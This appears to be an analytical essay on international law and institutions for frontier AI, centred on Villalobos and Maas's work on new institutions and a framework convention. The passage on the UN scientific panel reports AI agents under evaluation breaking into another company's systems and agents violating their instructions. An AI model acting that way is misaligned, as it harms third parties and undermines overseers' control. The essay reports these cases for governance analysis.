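# José Jaime Villalobos on international law and institutions for frontier AI

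## Villalobos's career and what existing international law says about AI

José Jaime Villalobos is a Costa Rican international lawyer who works on rules and institutions for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. He holds a master's degree from Cambridge and a doctorate from Victoria University of Wellington. At the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), he and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas wrote a 2023 review of proposals for international AI institutions. They also wrote a handbook chapter on a framework convention for AI, a treaty that would set broad duties first and leave the detail to later agreements. Villalobos has since moved from research to advocacy and is now Multilateral Governance Lead at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. FLI's page on him describes his main task as building a new international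 regime for AI. He remains a research affiliate of LawAI.

Whether AI needs a new regime depends partly on what states already owe one another.

### Where binding international law comes from

States' binding obligations come from treaties, customary international law and general principles of law, since no world parliament exists to legislate for them. Villalobos and Maas explain these three sources in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, their chapter on the framework convention. The list comes from the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court.

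A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, and it binds only the states that join it. Custom consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, so it can bind a state that hasn't signed anything. General principles are broader ideas that recur across legal systems, such as good faith, and lawyers rely on them mostly where no treaty or custom settles the question.

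Most of what governments have agreed about AI is soft law, which consists of declarations, codes and standards that guide states without binding them. Examples include the recommendations of the OECD (2019) and UNESCO (2021), the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and the G7's code of conduct for developers. A government that ignores one of these may face political consequences, but it breaks no law. The first binding instruments on AI, the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention, came only in 2024.

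### Five approaches to governing AI internationally

Maas and Villalobos (2023) sort the field into five approaches in *International AI Institutions*. The approaches differ mainly in how much confidence their supporters have in existing law and organisations.

Some governments and scholars would regulate AI at home without waiting for international agreement, and rely on the effects abroad. A country can affect AI development elsewhere directly by restricting exports of the chips that developers need. Its rules can also have indirect effects, because a company that must meet strict rules in a large market may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere. This is the idea behind the "Brussels Effect" of EU law.

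Many international lawyers prefer to apply existing law to AI. They think states wrote much of that law in technology-neutral terms, so human rights law, the law of armed conflict and the rules on state responsibility already cover it and only need to be clarified. States took this approach to submarine warfare and cyberwar, with mixed success.

A more cautious group concedes that the law has gaps but would fill them by adapting existing bodies. The International Telecommunication Union or the UN's civil aviation agency could take on more AI work, and the G20 could add a coordinating committee. States could also attach memoranda to old treaties explaining that the treaties cover AI systems.

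Most of the review covers proposals for new institutions based on older ones, such as an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It groups these proposals into seven institutional models. The most ambitious proposals are for wholly new models, because their proponents think past institutions offer few designs worth copying. One example is "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators to oversee AI companies.

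Maas and Villalobos concentrate on new institutions because they think such bodies might cope better with the novelty and stakes of advanced AI. (They mostly use "advanced AI", which is slightly broader than frontier AI because it includes narrow systems that can outperform people at particular tasks.) But they caution that proposals based on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed. States now frequently extend existing norms or adapt existing bodies instead of founding new ones. The United States in particular has shifted from treaties towards non-binding agreements, and some scholars think international organisations matter less than they once did. Maas and Villalobos conclude that these trends should temper, or at least inform, any plan for a new institution.

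This is a considerable concession, since the two authors write mainly about new institutions. It also makes it more useful to know what the existing rules can do, because governments seem most willing to use them.

### What Villalobos has said about existing law

Villalobos has so far published little on how existing international law applies to AI. In the framework convention chapter, he and Maas write that custom and general principles receive less attention than treaties, but that nobody should underestimate their role in governing advanced AI. A footnote names two rules. The first is the principle of distinction, which requires parties to an armed conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids them to target civilians. This duty still applies when a commander uses an AI system to select targets. The second is the no-harm principle, a state's customary duty to take reasonable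 care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. The chapter then turns to treaties without trying to work out how either rule would apply to an AI developer.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Villalobos is an affiliate, lists him as lead author of a forthcoming book that compares several international legal regimes to draw out general principles of law as "building blocks" for AI governance. Neither the book nor a separate paper by him on existing law appears to have been published. Much will depend on what he means by "building blocks". If a duty recurs in the law on nuclear material, hazardous waste and pathogens, one could argue that it already binds states where AI is concerned, or one could treat it as good drafting material for a future treaty. The second claim is far more modest and much easier to defend.

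His one other project in this area began from the assumption that existing law falls short. In July 2024, while he was still at LawAI, FLI published details of a $15,000 grant to him for *International Treaty on the Prohibition of Misaligned Artificial General Intelligence*. "Misaligned" describes an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. He proposed to compare legal instruments that prohibit potentially existential dangers, from nuclear weapons to greenhouse gas emissions above a cap, then look for ways current legal frameworks might fail against artificial general intelligence and recommend how a treaty could do better.

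### An illustration: damage across a border

A hypothetical case helps show how far the no-harm principle might reach. Suppose a company in state A builds a powerful AI model, and a criminal group uses it to find flaws in the control software of state B's power grid and shuts the grid down for a week. If the two states have no treaty on AI, what did A owe B?

States are not generally responsible for what private persons do, so A is not responsible for the group's crime merely because the model came from its territory. B's claim would have to be based on A's own failure to take care.

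The most recent major statement of that duty is the ICJ's unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight as statements of existing law. According to *Climate*, a summary by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), the court affirmed that states must prevent significant damage to the environment and cooperate in good faith. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld, adds that climate treaties do not displace the customary duty, which requires states to adopt appropriate rules and measures and exercise a heightened degree of diligence. States owe these obligations to the international community as a whole, according to *A landmark climate verdict*, a note by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

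In the invented case, this is a duty of conduct, so the blackout alone would not put A in breach. B would have to show that A could foresee this sort of misuse and did less about it than a careful state with A's means would have. If A required developers to test models for hacking ability before release, had officials who acted on bad results, and warned B as soon as it learned of the attack, it probably did enough. If A's own agencies had reported that such models could break into industrial systems and A passed no rules, B has a serious argument.

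This is still an argument by analogy, because the court was dealing with the environment rather than with something like a power grid. The authority that Villalobos and Maas cite for the no-harm principle is also a textbook on environmental law. Other scholars have tried to apply duties of care to AI. For instance, *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023) discusses due diligence as a way of managing AI's risks under international law. The ICJ has not yet applied the climate opinion's reasoning to an AI model in any ruling.

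Even if a court accepted the analogy, A could still choose its own precautions, because the duty sets no limit on how capable a model may be. B would have no right to inspect A's laboratories, so it would be hard to prove what A knew. No agency would set common standards or order a dangerous training run to stop. B could bring a claim afterwards if it found a court with jurisdiction over A. That claim would be worth something after a week without power, but very little after a catastrophe that neither state could reverse.

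### Do precaution and the right to life already oblige states to act?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong who are not Villalobos's co-authors, think existing law goes much further. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they argue that states are already legally obliged to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. Under its best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states may not treat gaps in the science as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" when the environment faces serious or irreversible harm. Experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all, and Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle addresses this kind of disagreement. They argue that it now applies beyond environmental law, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and the World Trade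 Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. They also read it as a duty to act. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence, and held that the resulting obligation applies where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

Human rights law then provides the obligation to regulate and, unlike precaution, has tribunals that can hear complaints. Human rights treaties bind states, but private companies build much of the most advanced AI. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on the state's positive obligations. Besides refraining from arbitrary killing, a state must protect people from threats that others create. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, even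 ones that never result in a death. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* it considered dangers from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years away. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities.

If this is right, state A would have had to supervise its developer before any attack, and to guard against dangers whose existence scientists still dispute. B's citizens might even have a complaint of their own, since the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted that a state can be responsible for environmental harm to people beyond its borders.

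The argument is weakest on the legal status of precaution, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary evidence in their own footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. The 2011 law-of-the-sea opinion found only "a trend" towards custom. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst holds that in general international law the principle is confined to the environment. Others accept the principle but give it a narrower role. On one reading, it only justifies a state's choice to regulate, for example when a trading partner objects. Support has since grown, and in 2024 the law-of-the-sea tribunal said that states must apply the precautionary approach, but it was again addressing pollution, this time of the oceans by greenhouse gases.

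The right to life is a firmer legal basis, because states accept it both in treaties and as custom. But its precedents, too, concern threats quite different from AI. The Human Rights Committee explicitly endorsed precaution when discussing environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The dangerous activities in the European cases included a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes. Where the threat is to particular individuals, the European court has asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate" risk, a test that would be hard to meet with a disputed forecast of extinction. A court could extend these cases to frontier AI, and Druzin and colleagues give it reasons to, but none of the decisions they cite does so.

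Critics of precautionary AI rules also object to the policy itself. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulation would give up certain benefits to guard against speculative harm, and that it should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, one of the precautionary principle's best-known critics, who makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. For those he accepts a large margin of safety, provided that governments achieve it by the least costly means. This helps to show that regulating would be reasonable, but not that international law already requires it. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate. Druzin and colleagues expressly leave the content of the regulation to others.

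## Seven models for an international AI institution

In their September 2023 review, *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos collected proposals from scholars, companies and campaign groups and sorted them into seven models by the main function of each proposed body. For each model, they list the precedents people usually cite, some neglected precedents they considered promising, the proposals for an AI version, and any published criticism. In total, they list 35 common precedents, 24 little-discussed ones and 49 proposals. They define an institution broadly enough to include the World Trade Organization, a treaty's small secretariat and an informal club such as the G7.

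One organisation can fall under several models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, falls under four because it coordinates national policy, enforces restrictions, receives early notice of accidents and keeps a reserve of reactor fuel. People who want an "IAEA for AI" may therefore want quite different things.

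| Model | Function | Familiar precedent | AI proposal | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Establish the facts and leave policy to governments | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI | The science is too young and too contested |
| Political consensus and norms | Help states agree on a response, often through soft law | OECD | International AI Organisation that hosts talks and sets standards | A broad membership agrees on very little |
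| Policy coordination | Align national rules and standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | International body that certifies countries' oversight of AI | Standards may fall behind the technology, and states may not join |
| Enforcement of restrictions | Stop dangerous technology from being built or spread | IAEA | International AI Safety Agency that approves large training runs | Inspectors cannot safeguard AI like nuclear material |
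| Emergency response | Warn of incidents and contain them | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board | It may act too late |
| Joint research | Pool money, talent and computing power | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | AI Safety Project | It could drain safety staff from AI companies and leak their models |
| Sharing of benefits | Give poorer states access to the technology | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative | It could spread dangerous capabilities |

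### How the models differ

A scientific body reports what researchers know, and governments decide what to do about it. The IPCC's motto is that its work should be relevant to policy but never prescribe it. Political forums negotiate the response, and their main difficulty is deciding how many states to include. As Maas and Villalobos report, a forum open to every state may move slowly and agree only to the minimal terms all of them accept, while a small club is quicker but risks splitting the regime if it leaves out a country like China.

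Policy coordination works best where states already want compatible rules, while enforcement is for cases where someone has a reason to break them. Robert Trager and colleagues propose a scheme that does some of both. An international organisation would certify whole countries, instead of individual companies, for the quality of their AI oversight. Other states would then put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and any country whose supply chains include AI from them. Each government would supervise its own developers, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to take trade secrets. The obvious weakness is that the scheme needs large markets to take part. Some evidence on this comes from standard-setting, where American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical standards but their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

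Emergency bodies respond when prevention has failed. The Geotechnology Stability Board proposed by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman would coordinate national regulators and might block uploads of highly dangerous open-source models. Maas and Villalobos found few critics of this model but raised their own objection that countermeasures against a misaligned system already in use could come far too slowly.

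Proposals for joint research range from modest to extreme. Lewis Ho and colleagues want an AI Safety Project with plenty of computing power and access to companies' models. LAION, an open-source AI group, wants a public supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 top-end chips. Andrea Miotti goes furthest, proposing a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility, with a moratorium everywhere else on systems above a set amount of computing power. This resembles the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal, never adopted, for an international monopoly on nuclear activities. Critics doubt that a crash programme suits the problem, because the Manhattan Project had one goal, while AI safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

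Sharing the benefits of AI can be one side of a bargain as well as a form of development aid. Eoghan Stafford and Trager argue that when one country is far ahead in AI, those behind may do better by accepting access to the technology than by racing, and the leader keeps its lead by offering it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is based on a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and get help with civilian nuclear power. Such a bargain is difficult with AI because much of what makes a system useful also makes it dangerous if misused.

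### What an "IAEA for AI" would do

Enforcement has attracted the most ambitious plans of the seven models. The plans in *International AI Institutions* differ, but their main parts could form a single system. States would register advanced chips with an international agency, an idea Avital Balwit discusses, so the agency would know where anyone could train a powerful model. Developers would need the agency's approval for training runs above a certain size, as the campaign group PauseAI proposes. Oliver Guest adds on-site inspections and mechanisms built into the chips, which would let the agency verify what developers had told it. Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI would also let the agency audit finished systems, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment.

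Authors disagree about what should happen to a state that refuses. Simon Chesterman prefers graduated enforcement and a narrow mandate, with a red line against autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control and against systems that might prove uncontrollable. Reinmar Nindler would let the UN Security Council authorise force in extreme cases. This part of the review also cites a call by the Future of Life Institute, which Villalobos later joined, for international agreements to limit the spread of particularly high-risk AI.

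The most common objection is that the nuclear analogy fails. Stewart argues that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as the IAEA safeguards nuclear material. Uranium is a scarce material that inspectors can weigh, but a trained model is a computer file that anyone can copy once they obtain it. Similarly, according to the Russian news report *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (Lenta.ru, 2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

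This objection is strong against any plan to track finished models, but weaker against plans to track chips and data centres, which are physical and, for the largest training runs, hard to hide. But an agency that watched only hardware could do little about a model that had already leaked. Stewart thinks the IAEA's advisory missions are a better example to follow. They visit countries early in a nuclear programme and assess whether their regulation is ready. A similar service for AI would need far less intrusive powers.

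Other critics accept that inspection might work but doubt that states would agree to it. Bill Drexel and Michael Depp think such close oversight would be too difficult to negotiate. Jeremy Howard would oppose it even if states agreed, because central control over frontier models would favour the companies that already have them and anyone willing to steal one.

The IAEA also took forty years to acquire its main powers. States founded it in 1957, but its first safeguards document dates from 1961. It took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only after the NPT of 1968, and the Additional Protocol, which strengthened its powers of verification, came in 1997. An AI agency that developed this slowly would be of little use. Even with its current powers, as Maas and Villalobos note, the IAEA's strength depends on supporting treaties and on incentives for states to take part.

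### Precedents that get less attention

The IAEA grew slowly, but other inspectorates may not have to. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), one of the neglected precedents in the review, had inspection powers from the day it opened in 1997 because states had written them into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiating that convention had taken more than a decade, however, so much of the delay came earlier. The OPCW is also a closer match for AI in one respect, since it inspects commercial plants that make ordinary products from chemicals with military uses. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Robinson and the OPCW's former head, Ahmet Üzümcü, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

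In September 1986, only five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a much narrower instrument, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to promptly notify others of an accident whose radioactive release may cross a border. An AI version could require governments to report serious incidents without giving anyone the right to enter a laboratory. That would presumably make it easier to accept, but it would not prevent the incidents themselves. *International AI Institutions* lists the convention as a promising model for early warning, alongside the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency.

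The review's other suggestions for enforcement include the database of import and export reports under the treaty on trade in endangered species, and the International Maritime Organization's role in registering ships. Both involve tracking things that move between countries, which is roughly what a chip registry would have to do. Maas and Villalobos mention these precedents briefly and do not work out how they would apply.

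### What the review leaves open

The review is more useful as a catalogue of models than as a guide to choosing among them. Maas and Villalobos acknowledge that they do not always assess whether a model would achieve its aims, and they call for research on which ones would reduce risk in practice. Some of the studies they cite show states obeying the letter of a treaty while evading its purpose, but others find that even non-binding norms can change what governments do.

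They also leave open whether one body could combine several functions. An "integrated regulator", for example, might both align national rules and verify that states follow them. They don't choose a host either. A new body could be a UN agency, or it could begin in a regional organisation such as the EU, in a club such as the G7, or in a coalition of states and companies. It could even start informally and become more formal over time, as a 1940s trade agreement grew into the World Trade Organization. Most of the 49 proposals give little help with these choices because they seldom specify the features an institution would need. The review leaves out treaties that create no organisation. One of its questions for later research, which the two authors went on to study, is how well framework conventions have worked.

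### The UN's scientific panel

Since 2023 the UN has created bodies that fit the scientific and political models, so the critics' predictions can now be compared with events. One critic, Huw Roberts, had warned that AI governance was too immature for a body like the IPCC. Almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the IPCC, and scientists agreed less about some of AI's risks. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues added that researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need, which is less of a problem for climate scientists.

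The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, through a resolution that Spain and Costa Rica steered. On 12 February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

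The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions. It estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late for action to help.

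A second publication, the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), followed on 21 September. It concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In it, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio says the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that keeping AI safe may now concern the collective security of states as well as how companies run themselves.

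So a panel can work quickly, and its members, who include Americans, Chinese and a Russian, can agree on a good deal. They also had a starting point, because Bengio had already chaired an international report on AI safety. But the UN achieved this speed by making the panel much lighter than the IPCC. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, explains the differences in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and its founding resolution did not say how it would settle its rules. Its short briefs, such as the one on the OpenAI incident, get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

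One drawback of independence from governments is that no state has approved the preliminary report. A government that has approved a summary of the science finds it awkward to dispute it later. The report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, none of whom has to endorse every point, and it does not speak for the UN.

Independence from industry is harder to show. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed some of the AI companies it has assessed. Ukraine had earlier objected to the Russian member over his links to a state-owned bank.

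On this evidence, Roberts was right to doubt that AI could have its own IPCC so soon. The panel says that methods of evaluating AI are underdeveloped and that the institutions for independent assessment are "embryonic". But opposition from the country where many of the leading developers are based has so far mattered more than the disagreement among scientists that worried the critics. A fuller test will come in 2027, when the panel is due to publish its first comprehensive report.

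### The Global Dialogue

The UN's political forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries.

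The delegations agreed on little. The lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk! compared their statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights at all. The delegations also said very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. Universal access to the technology was the only recurring theme that might produce commitments.

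The meeting's main product was an 18-page summary by its two co-chairs, published on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw four areas of "emerging convergence", including AI's promise for development and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. Protecting children was another frequent theme. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator. The 2023 review described the same problem. The next co-chairs are to work towards common understandings on priority areas at a second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

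Agreement on access could still be useful for safety. If Stafford and Trager are right about the bargain, the leading countries would offer access in return for restrictions. Access and safety also overlap in practice. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, on a seldom discussed gap, the lack of capacity to oversee AI. A country that can test models for itself is better placed to take part in any later system of inspection. But nobody at the UN has yet made a bargain of access for restrictions, and the United States has shown little interest in one. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported a global framework.

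### A patchwork instead of a single agency

For now, a patchwork of institutions looks more likely than a single agency. Some of the scholars Maas and Villalobos cite on adapting existing bodies already preferred a patchwork in 2023. They described a crowded "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in overall charge, and wanted a decentralised but coordinated response.

Events since then fit that description. The G7 and the OECD do their own work on AI, and Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted a summit. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss safety outside the UN, at a bilateral meeting planned for September 2026. According to the EJIL: Talk! post, the Global Dialogue will probably not replace any of these forums, but it can give governments a place to compare their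 approaches and perhaps make them compatible.

A patchwork of institutions suits some of the seven models better than others. Several bodies can assess the science or draft standards at the same time, and a state that stays out of one may join another. Enforcement is much harder to divide this way. If inspectors could enter data centres only in states that had invited them, a developer could move its most dangerous work to a state that had not.

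## The case for a framework convention on AI

Inspection works only if nearly all states take part, so it matters a great deal whether a single treaty could bring them in. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine a hypothetical Framework Convention on AI (FCAI) that would aim for worldwide membership. They conclude that it may be the most workable option, provided that states write firm obligations into it wherever they already agree.

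The draft dates from about September 2024, since the two authors last consulted a source on 30 August that year. Oxford University Press listed *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI* (2026), edited by Philipp Hacker and colleagues, for publication around 25 August 2026. Its last chapter, "International Perspectives", is by the same two authors and is presumably the same work.

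### How a framework convention works

A framework convention regulates a subject in two steps. States first accept binding but vague duties, and later fill in the detail through further agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas add that these treaties are generally multilateral, often intended to include every state, and "law-making", meaning that each state must do its part whether or not the others do theirs. Usually only states that have joined the parent convention can join its protocols.

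A framework convention normally has three parts. It sets objectives for itself and for whatever states later add to it. It imposes broad duties, such as taking "measures" towards those objectives, which bind its members even if no protocol follows. It also creates bodies to continue the work, usually a secretariat and a conference of the parties, where member states meet regularly to oversee and develop the treaty. The UN climate convention of 1992 has this structure, and its members later negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement through its conference.

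Under the piecemeal approach, states regulate a single issue as it stands when they negotiate, and they set up no process for follow-up agreements. Most proposed AI treaties take this approach. For example, one treaty might ban autonomous weapons and another restrict large training runs, each with its own members and no link between them.

### Why start with a vague treaty?

Villalobos and Maas began their argument with a forecast that rival blocs might write competing treaties if the trends of 2024 continued. The United States and its allies could agree on a treaty about the safety of AI models, with obligations mild enough to protect their lead. Countries of the Global South that felt excluded, perhaps led by China, could respond with a treaty that emphasised sharing AI's benefits and imposed strict rules on risk. Villalobos and Maas saw signs of this split in two General Assembly resolutions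 of 2024, an American-led one on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese-led one on helping countries build their AI capacity. The two regimes could impose conflicting rules and entrench the division between their members.

This forecast now looks too optimistic about the United States. At the UN in July 2026, an American official rejected global governance of AI, so the more immediate risk seems to be that the country will not join any treaty.

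The next premise is that states agree more easily on vague duties than on exact ones. An FCAI could contain general duties to reduce the risks of advanced AI, the main concern of one bloc, and to share its benefits, the main concern of the other. Members would also get a seat in all later negotiations. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who argues that a standing conference limits a state's freedom to choose new negotiating partners for every issue.

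They cite the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states negotiated during the Cold War, as a precedent for bridging a political divide. In 1995 its members adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, the kind of early ban that people want for AI. But they later discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and still had not agreed on a protocol by the end of 2025.

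The remaining premises concern uncertainty. Early on, regulators of a new technology know too little about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know more, the technology is hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A detailed AI treaty written under pressure might regulate the wrong things, and because treaties are very difficult to amend, the mistake could last for decades. A two-step treaty would secure the members and set up the institutions and procedures now, and leave the exact rules until people understand AI better.

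In the meantime, ambitious governments can do more than a vague duty requires. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for example, suggests taxes and price policies but leaves its members free to go further.

I find this chain of premises plausible up to the last step.

 Keeping options open is valuable only if understanding improves faster than the danger grows, and the history of framework conventions gives reason for doubt.

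### How long protocols take

Villalobos and Maas raise the main objections themselves. Some governments will do no more than the vague minimum the convention requires. They cite research that partly attributes the delay in cutting emissions to the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations. States may also join the parent convention and then refuse the protocols that would give it force, or take many years over them.

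| Framework convention (in force) | Later agreement (in force) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1994) | Kyoto Protocol (2005) | 11 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Paris Agreement (2016) | 22 years |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol (2003) | 10 years |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol (2014) | 21 years |
| Ozone layer (1988) | Montreal Protocol (1989) | Less than 4 months |

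These gaps are a rough measure of delay. Much of the gap for the Kyoto Protocol was spent waiting for ratifications after states adopted it in 1997. The Paris Agreement came so late partly because it followed Kyoto, and it took effect within a year of its adoption. The ozone figure understates the delay. States signed the ozone convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989, so even the quickest of these regimes took almost four years to go from a first signature to binding limits.

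METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, but delegates who negotiated at Montreal's pace could easily finish with rules for models that developers had long since replaced. The finding supports the premise that fixed rules go out of date, but it also makes waiting for protocols look much more dangerous.

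The delays may have a deeper cause. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, on whom Villalobos and Maas rely for much of their account, argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked. If so, they will face the same disagreement when they negotiate the protocols. An FCAI could then do harm by giving the impression that the world had regulated AI and by drawing attention away from better solutions.

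### The hybrid design

Villalobos and Maas respond by combining the two approaches in a hybrid convention, which covers a wide subject in general terms but includes detailed obligations where states agree. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, set detailed rules for shipping waste across borders and left liability for damage to a later protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, but it had still not entered into force 25 years later, which is a good reason to put as much as possible into the parent treaty.

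An FCAI of this kind would contain red lines, meaning outright bans on certain types or uses of AI. An existing or new institution would verify compliance from the start. If states would not accept a full verification system, the convention could create a basic one, which the conference of the parties could strengthen later, perhaps without a protocol.

The convention would also list the protocols that its members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. One could cover AI safety and the evaluation of models. The list would help the conference plan its work, but members would not be obliged to reach agreement, and they could miss any deadlines.

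Economic incentives would probably do more. Members could make access to their markets depend on meeting international standards for managing risk, or reserve certain benefits of AI for states that comply. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with states outside it. Villalobos and Maas say that research has demonstrated the value of linking legal duties to economic incentives. The study they cite, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), found that trade and finance treaties were the exception, and that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice likely to improve the others. These findings offer some support for the hybrid, but they don't show that trade incentives would make an AI treaty work.

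### Testing a red line against today's agents

One suggested red line would ban developing or deploying "highly advanced AI systems that could undertake longer-range planning". Other suggested bans cover systems that might be misaligned and systems that people could misuse very easily and widely.

In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects. According to METR, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. Work of that length usually takes a person several days and requires some planning.

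Whether such products cross the line depends on what "highly advanced" and "longer-range" mean, and the chapter defines neither phrase precisely enough to settle it. Its general definition of advanced AI gives Claude Opus, a 2024 model, as an example. On a broad reading, the ban would therefore cover products that people already use every day, and the states where their makers are based would be very unlikely to sign it. The ban on potentially misaligned systems would cover even more, since no developer can yet rule out misalignment in a frontier model.

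The planning ban can be read more narrowly. Villalobos and Maas base it on a 2024 *Science* article by Michael Cohen and colleagues, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* proposes banning only dangerously capable agents that are designed to choose whatever plan best serves a goal over a long period. Most shopping assistants would still be allowed. But inspectors would need to know how a developer had trained a system and what it could do, and both are harder to establish than whether a factory makes a banned chemical.

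States could instead write a numerical threshold into an annex and let the conference revise it. The Montreal Protocol again offers a model, because a majority of its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the vote binds them all. Without a procedure like this, a red line precise enough to enforce would soon be out of date.

### Does the hybrid assume the agreement it is meant to create?

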